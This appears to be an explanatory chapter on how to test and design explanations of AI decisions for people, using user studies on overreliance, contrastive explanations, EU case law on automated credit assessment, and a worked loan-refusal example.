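| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people feel that they understand | Whether they do |
| Prediction | Whether they can tell what the model will output for a new input | Whether they can tell if that output is right |
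| Spotting errors | Whether they reject the model's wrong advice | Whether they reject its good advice too |
| Joint decision | How often the person and the model together get the right answer | Whether the explanation contributed anything |

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." Eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of systems such as cruise control, and gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were at once sparse, partly irrelevant and partly incorrect, so the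 test does not show whether people would give a lower rating to an explanation that was clear and detailed but false.

Hoffman and colleagues intended satisfaction to be one test among several. They hypothesise that a good and satisfying explanation helps people form an accurate idea of the system, which helps them trust it to the right degree and use it well. Each step could fail, so they recommend measuring each one. Questionnaires about people's impressions are still common. A review cited in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found that questionnaires in user studies mainly ask about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust.

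Prediction is harder to fake, but nobody could work out a large network's output by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of simple models, and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations increased. One can still ask people whether a particular change to the input would change the output, as Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus. Their tools did not improve its predictions, so an explanation that looks informative can also be of no help to an AI reader.

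The joint decision seems the most important measure for a bank, but a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose that the network gives a loan officer the right advice on 80 of 100 applications:

| | Right decisions when the advice is right | Right decisions when the advice is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| Advice with an explanation | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

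The explanation leaves the total unchanged, but the officer now accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 8. Overreliance, the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, has therefore risen from 40% to 60%. If the bank employs the officer to catch the network's mistakes, the explanation has made the officer worse at that job.

### When the measures disagree

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

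In one experiment, 183 people only had to predict what an AI would say about meals, and 62% of them preferred explanations that showed pictures to ones that listed ingredients. In another, people had to judge the meals themselves, and 63% of the 65 who saw explanations preferred the ingredients. They also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but when its advice was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with pictures.

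The researchers suspect that the ingredients took more effort to think through. People predicting the AI's answer had to make this effort, but those judging meals could skip it and accept the advice. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the pictures, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. So asking people to think aloud, a standard way of observing them, can change which explanation they prefer.

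Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In all eight earlier studies they examined where explanations had seemed to help, the AI alone would have done better than the team. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations in such studies may help only by persuading people to defer to a more accurate system.

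Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, while others also saw explanations. The teams did better than either partner alone in all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. With beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer.

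In the beer and law school tasks, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the loan officer's case. But in the book review task, when the AI was wrong, people did about 5% better with these explanations than when they saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes in that task were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

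People's ratings did not reflect this lack of benefit. Bansal and colleagues also tested expert-written explanations, which argued for a second answer as well when the AI was unsure. In the law school task, 63% of people who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Of these experiments, the law school task is the most like asking a chatbot. One of the researchers wrote a short, plausible argument for every possible answer, so even the AI's mistakes came with good-sounding reasons. A language model can do the same in seconds. But the AI in this experiment was right only 65% of the time, and current language models would do far better on such questions. Accepting their advice would lead to fewer mistakes, but people might also become less inclined to look for the remaining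 ones.

### A model that people could see through

An explanation can also help people predict a model's output without helping them use the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest version started with a fixed amount and added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. Some people could see this formula, while others saw only the model's predictions. Other versions used eight facts about each apartment instead of two.

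For each apartment, the researchers recorded the model's prediction, $m$, the person's guess of what the model would predict, $u_m$, and the person's own estimate of the price, $u_a$. They then calculated

$$\text{error in predicting the model}=|m-u_m|,\qquad \text{departure from its advice}=|m-u_a| .$$

People who saw the two-part formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow it more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-part version. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

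The researchers also included a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overvalued. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but only for people who got no warning that the apartment was unusual. The formula probably distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

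Transparency did help the researchers, however. They could see how much the model added to the price for each bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with too many. The formula therefore helped people look for the model's weaknesses, but hindered people pricing one apartment after another. Similarly, seeing a loan model's formula might help a bank's engineers but hinder its loan officers.

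### When explanations make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why many explanations had failed to reduce overreliance. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the AI's advice.

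They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which are hard to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance.
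- When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong advice as much as they did with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The last result resembles that of the photocopier experiment, where a real reason seemed to matter more when the favour was large. Both suggest that people accept reasons carelessly partly because little is at stake. This is a reason to be cautious about all these experiments, since most participants were doing short online tasks for a few dollars.

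Explanations also work unusually well for mazes, because anyone who follows the path without meeting a wall knows that the exit is correct. An attribution for the refused loan may show that income counted most, but the loan officer still cannot tell from it whether the applicant would have repaid.

An explanation can make an answer easier to check even if it does not describe how the model found the answer. The researchers drew the paths in the mazes themselves, so the paths could not have matched any real AI's reasoning. Claude's schoolbook account of addition is also useful to a pupil because it makes the answer easier to check. For many uses of language models, such as mathematics or programming, an explanation that people can check may be more valuable than a true account of the model's internal steps.

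### What satisfaction is good for

Satisfaction still matters, because people are unlikely to keep reading explanations they find confusing or useless. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations in real work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a similar point about simple models. If people are more willing to use a model they can understand, decisions could improve even if the formula itself adds nothing, because people with any version of the model priced ordinary apartments better than people without one.

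Satisfaction can also accompany real gains. In the experiment on judging meals, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more, found it more helpful and were right more often (74%) than those who saw only its advice (68%). The ratings would have led to the right choice about whether to provide explanations, and were misleading only about which explanation was better at exposing mistakes. Even so, people could have done at least as well by always accepting the AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time.

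Satisfaction ratings are therefore a reasonable way to find out whether people will use an explanation. Low ratings are a good reason to improve it, but high ratings are much weaker evidence that it works.

### How to test an explanation on people

A test of an explanation should begin with what the person using it needs to do. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the network's advice, so the bank should test its explanations on officers making that decision, and not only ask them to predict the network's score. It could use past loans, since it knows which were repaid, and include enough cases where the network was wrong. The officers should be able to ignore the explanation, as they could at work.

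The bank would then need to compare three groups. The first would see only the network's advice and its confidence, since Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added little to these. The second would also see an empty explanation, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given a reason at all. The third would see the real explanation instead. The bank should also calculate how well the network would have done alone.

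For each group, the bank should report how often the officers accepted right advice, how often they accepted wrong advice, and how long they took. It could then decide whether fewer bad loans are worth a slower process or more refusals of people who would have repaid. A satisfaction rating would help the bank judge whether officers are likely to keep using the explanations after the test.

Other people would need a different test. A regulator should have to predict how the network treats new applications, including unusual ones, and an applicant should be able to say which changes would have led to approval. The bank would have to check separately that the explanation is faithful to the network, because an explanation that misdescribes how the network reached its score could still improve the officers' decisions.

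## What an explanation for people must contain

Before a bank can test an explanation on its loan officers and applicants, somebody must decide what to put in it. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain things to one another, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 of their publications for lessons that AI researchers could use. Miller thought that most AI researchers relied on their own idea of a good explanation. This is risky because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who does not.

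### How people explain things to each other

Miller draws four main conclusions:

- People ask for contrasts. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they do not mention the other.
- People select. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and pick one or two from what may be an endless number.
- People care more about causes than about probabilities. "Most applicants with your score fail to repay" is unsatisfying unless the bank also says why they fail.
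- People explain things in conversation, and adapt what they say to what they think the other person already believes.

These conclusions describe how people explain everyday events, and copying that behavior is not always wise. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so a bank that selected causes the same way would copy the biases too.

Contrastive explanations are easier to defend. *Explainable AI* (2017), following Lipton, points out that one can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing every cause, because one only has to find the difference between two cases. This is especially useful for large networks, since nobody can yet list all the causes of their outputs in a form people understand.

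### Six explanations of the same decision

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people really prefer contrasts and short selections. They analysed answers from 698 people in the United States, each of whom read one of six short stories about a decision by an AI system. In one, a bank refuses a loan to Jane, a 67-year-old who wants to renovate her home. The others involved a late arrival, good or bad medical news, and a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. People then ranked six explanations of the decision:

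| Kind of explanation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the factors behind the decision |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different about the person |
| Contrast with others | How the person differs from someone who got the opposite decision |
| Contrast with the past | How the person differs from a time when they got the opposite decision |
| Similar case, in brief | The main factors shared with someone who got the same decision |
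| Similar case, in full | All the factors shared with someone who got the same decision |

Across all the stories, the complete explanation came first for detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. People found it harder to pick out the important information in it, but thought it helped them most to understand the decision.

The exception was the refused loan, where people liked the counterfactual and the contrast with others best, and rated the complete explanation lower than people did in the other stories. When the system predicted a late arrival, a contrast with the past (heavy snow today, none on the usual journey) did about as well as the complete explanation.

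People also reacted differently to the same story. In written comments, 14 people said they disliked being compared with others, while 17 said they liked being compared with typical or similar people.

The study is good evidence against giving everyone a contrast. It is weaker evidence against selecting causes, because even the "complete" explanation was short enough to read in a survey. People who like a full list of five or ten factors may not want a list of thousands. Ahn and Alikhani also measured only what people thought of the explanations, which they acknowledge may differ from how well people understood the decisions.

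### Software agents that explain themselves

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied contrasts in software whose reasons are on record. Programmers give these agents explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, and a tree of possible plans. For example, an agent that wants coffee can go to the kitchen with a staff card, use the machine in Ann's office, or pay at a shop. Suppose it fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six items:

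1. It wanted kitchen coffee.
2. Its own card was available.
3. There was a staff card it could use.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, only the second and fifth items still belong in the answer, because the others would have been the same with either card.

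Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanations had more than ten items, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed about the same, even as the full ones grew longer.

Winikoff then asked 104 people about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Trust among people without explanations was in between and did not differ significantly from either group. In two of the six situations, people without explanations were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read the full explanation.

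When all the participants compared the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrast in two situations and the full explanation in two others, and had no clear preference in the other two. People given contrasts felt they understood the system better in only one of the six situations. This may be a coincidence, since six tests at the usual 5% threshold have a $1-0.95^6\approx26\%$ chance of at least one false positive if they are independent.

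The results may have varied because the alternative used in a contrastive explanation is not always the one people have in mind. In a pancake situation where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one used tossing the pancake as the alternative, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that people were not thinking of tossing. Approval is a more obvious alternative to refusing a loan, which may be why contrastive explanations did well in Jane's story.

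### Seven requirements

People may prefer a false explanation, so their preferences alone cannot determine what an explanation should contain. Those preferences, together with the evidence about faithfulness and about how well people understand when tested, support seven requirements.

An explanation should answer the question the person asked. A standard letter may correctly give low income as the reason for refusing a loan, but that doesn't answer an applicant who got a loan two years ago on the same income and wants to know what has changed. Winikoff proposes letting people state the alternative they have in mind.

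The explanation should also be true of the model, and the bank should say how it checked this, because readers cannot tell from the text whether it is true. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) takes a question about a diabetes prediction, runs a suitable technique such as SHAP, and has a language model write up the result. Of the 20 students and researchers who tried it, more than 90% said it helped them trust the AI, but the written explanations scored only 25% on a measure of faithfulness to the material they summarised. If the bank writes "we changed only your income and ran the model again", readers at least know what kind of evidence they are getting.

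Somebody has to select which causes to give, and they should say what they have left out. Otherwise readers will probably assume that nothing else mattered. Under the strict loan model, for example, an applicant who has both a low income and a missed payment, but is told only about the income, might spend a year earning more and be refused again. The bank also should not select causes by how convincing readers find them. In Ahn and Alikhani's study, some people favoured explanations that named a factor they already thought important, such as income, so a bank that wanted only to satisfy them would cite income whether or not it had affected the score.

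The explanation should use concepts that the person has or can learn. An engineer might find that the score depends on a feature that responds to short tenancies, frequent job changes and certain postcodes. Calling this feature "instability" would baffle an applicant with one of those postcodes who has spent ten years in the same flat and job, even though the label is easy to read. It would be better to describe the mixture and give an example. People need more of this help with unfamiliar subjects. People commenting on the medical stories mentioned particular factors only 22 times, while browsing history alone came up 53 times in comments on the film stories.

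An explanation must state its scope and confidence because what is true of one application may be false of the next. "An income of €31,000 would have been enough" is inadequate unless the bank adds that everything else must stay the same and, if it is about to retrain the model, says so. A range of values may also teach people more than a single value. In a user study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved people's understanding of a model compared with no explanation, while counterfactuals with single values did not. Stating confidence is consistent with Miller's point about probabilities, because "We are 90% sure that your address affected the score" still names a cause.

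People should be able to use an explanation, for example to predict another decision, correct a mistake or contest the result. A rejected loan applicant who is told "Applicants like you often default" has nothing to check. "We would have approved you if you had been ten years younger" is very useful to an applicant who suspects age discrimination, but not to one who wants to know how to get a loan. Prediction seems to be the hardest of these uses. Even in the study of ranges, explanations that helped people with individual decisions did not necessarily let them predict what the AI would decide.

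Finally, people need a way to ask follow-up questions, because the writer of an explanation may have misjudged what they know. Even a well-written letter fails this requirement if it has no contact details. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to ask questions in ordinary language. A chatbot could answer such questions cheaply, but it might misread them. For example, the part of MetaExplainer that translates questions for the computer had an F1 score of about 59%.

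### Where the requirements conflict

The most obvious conflict is between making an explanation complete and making it understandable, as with the bank's complete file of parameters. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes a related problem for simplified explanations, a trade-off between how much insight an approximation of a model gives, how simple it is, and how wide a range of cases it covers.

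Contrasts conflict with the need to be open about omissions, because many different changes might have reversed the decision. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) raises the question of what makes one change better than another. If the bank mentions only the change that is easiest for the applicant to make, it may never disclose that a different address would also have been enough, but listing every change would make the explanation long.

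An explanation can also harm other people or the bank. Comparing an applicant with a successful customer may reveal something about that customer. Mittelstadt lists further risks, including the loss of commercial secrets and people gaming the system once they know how it works. An applicant who learns that the model uses the applicant's bank balance on the day of the application could borrow money from a friend for that day.

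The bank can reduce some of these conflicts by giving a short answer first and more detail on request. But many people will read only the short answer, so the bank should decide in advance what goes into it. One sensible rule would be to mention every kind of entry that could have reversed the decision by itself, including those that embarrass the bank. The bank can simplify its explanations, but they should always be true, even when a false one would be more pleasant.

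### What European law requires

Lawyers used to disagree about whether EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that it does (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her credit standing as insufficient.

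The firm explained its assessment poorly. It told the customer that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the complexity of the system does not excuse failing to give one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But a national court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The explanation's main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and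 contest it.

This comes close to several of the seven requirements. The phrase "actually applied" rules out explanations that misdescribe the system, and the Court's suggestion about different data is a kind of counterfactual. But the ruling does not require companies to say how they checked an explanation or how confident they are in it.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer to receive much more, including the formula, the value given to each factor about her, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement. If a company says that some information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides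 how much the person may see. This is a reasonable way to keep explanations readable while still allowing them to be verified, as long as the authority or court has experts who can test the system.

The Court's ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. A person affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

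Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems that July, but not Article 86. Its practical effect is less certain, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed and will apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. A bank might argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk until then. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

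### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank refuses any application with a score above 0.70, and the average score is 0.50. The refused applicant earns €27,000 and has a score of 0.794. The bank could offer four explanations:

- A list of all the network's weights.
- An attribution chart that gives 0.15 to income, 0.10 to address and 0.044 to date of birth. These add up to the 0.294 by which the score exceeds the average.
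- A change that would have reversed the decision: with an income of €31,000, the score would have been 0.69.
- The model's own account, if the scorer is a language model: "The income is too low for a loan of this size."

Suppose also that the bank reruns the model with an address in the next district and gets a score of 0.68, so this change would have reversed the decision too.

| Requirement | Weights | Attribution chart | Reversing change | Model's own account |
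|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "why not approved?" | No | Partly, since it compares the score with the average | Yes | Perhaps |
| True of the model, and checked | True | True, if computed correctly | True, and easy to check | Unknown until tested |
| Selects causes and states omissions | No selection | Shows every entry, but not how they interact | Omits the address unless the bank adds it | Omits the address |
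| Uses familiar concepts | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| States scope and confidence | No | Not by itself | Only if the bank adds them | Not reliably |
| Helps the applicant act | Only with expert help | A little | Yes | Only if it is true |
| Allows follow-up questions | Only by rerunning the model | No | Yes, if the bank will test other changes | Yes |

The weights are nearly useless to the applicant, and the Court's ruling suggests that they would not meet the legal standard. They are much more useful to an authority with its own experts, who could run the model and check what the bank told the applicant.

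The attribution chart shows that the address mattered, which neither the income change nor the model's own account does. But it does not show how much more the applicant would have to earn, and it could mislead someone who read the 0.15 as the effect of a particular pay rise. It may be most useful for suggesting which entries the bank should change when it looks for changes that would reverse the decision.

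The model's own account is the easiest to read and to question further, but the bank should not treat it as evidence. The bank can test it by changing the income and the address separately. In this case the account is correct about income, because more income would have reversed the decision, but it leaves out the address.

The reversing change is the best starting point for the applicant. People in Jane's story liked this kind of explanation, and a court could accept it. It still needs a range, the other change and an account of how the bank found them. The bank could write:

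> We refused your application because our model scored it at 0.794, and we refuse applications that score above 0.70. We would have approved it at every income we tried from €31,000 to €45,000, or at an address in the next district. We found this by changing one entry at a time and rerunning the model. We did not test every address or change several entries together. These results apply only to the model we used on 3 November. You can contact us if any of your details are wrong or you would like us to test another change.

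The bank may be reluctant to mention the address, because the applicant could use it to complain of discrimination. But according to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of explaining a decision is to help people contest it.
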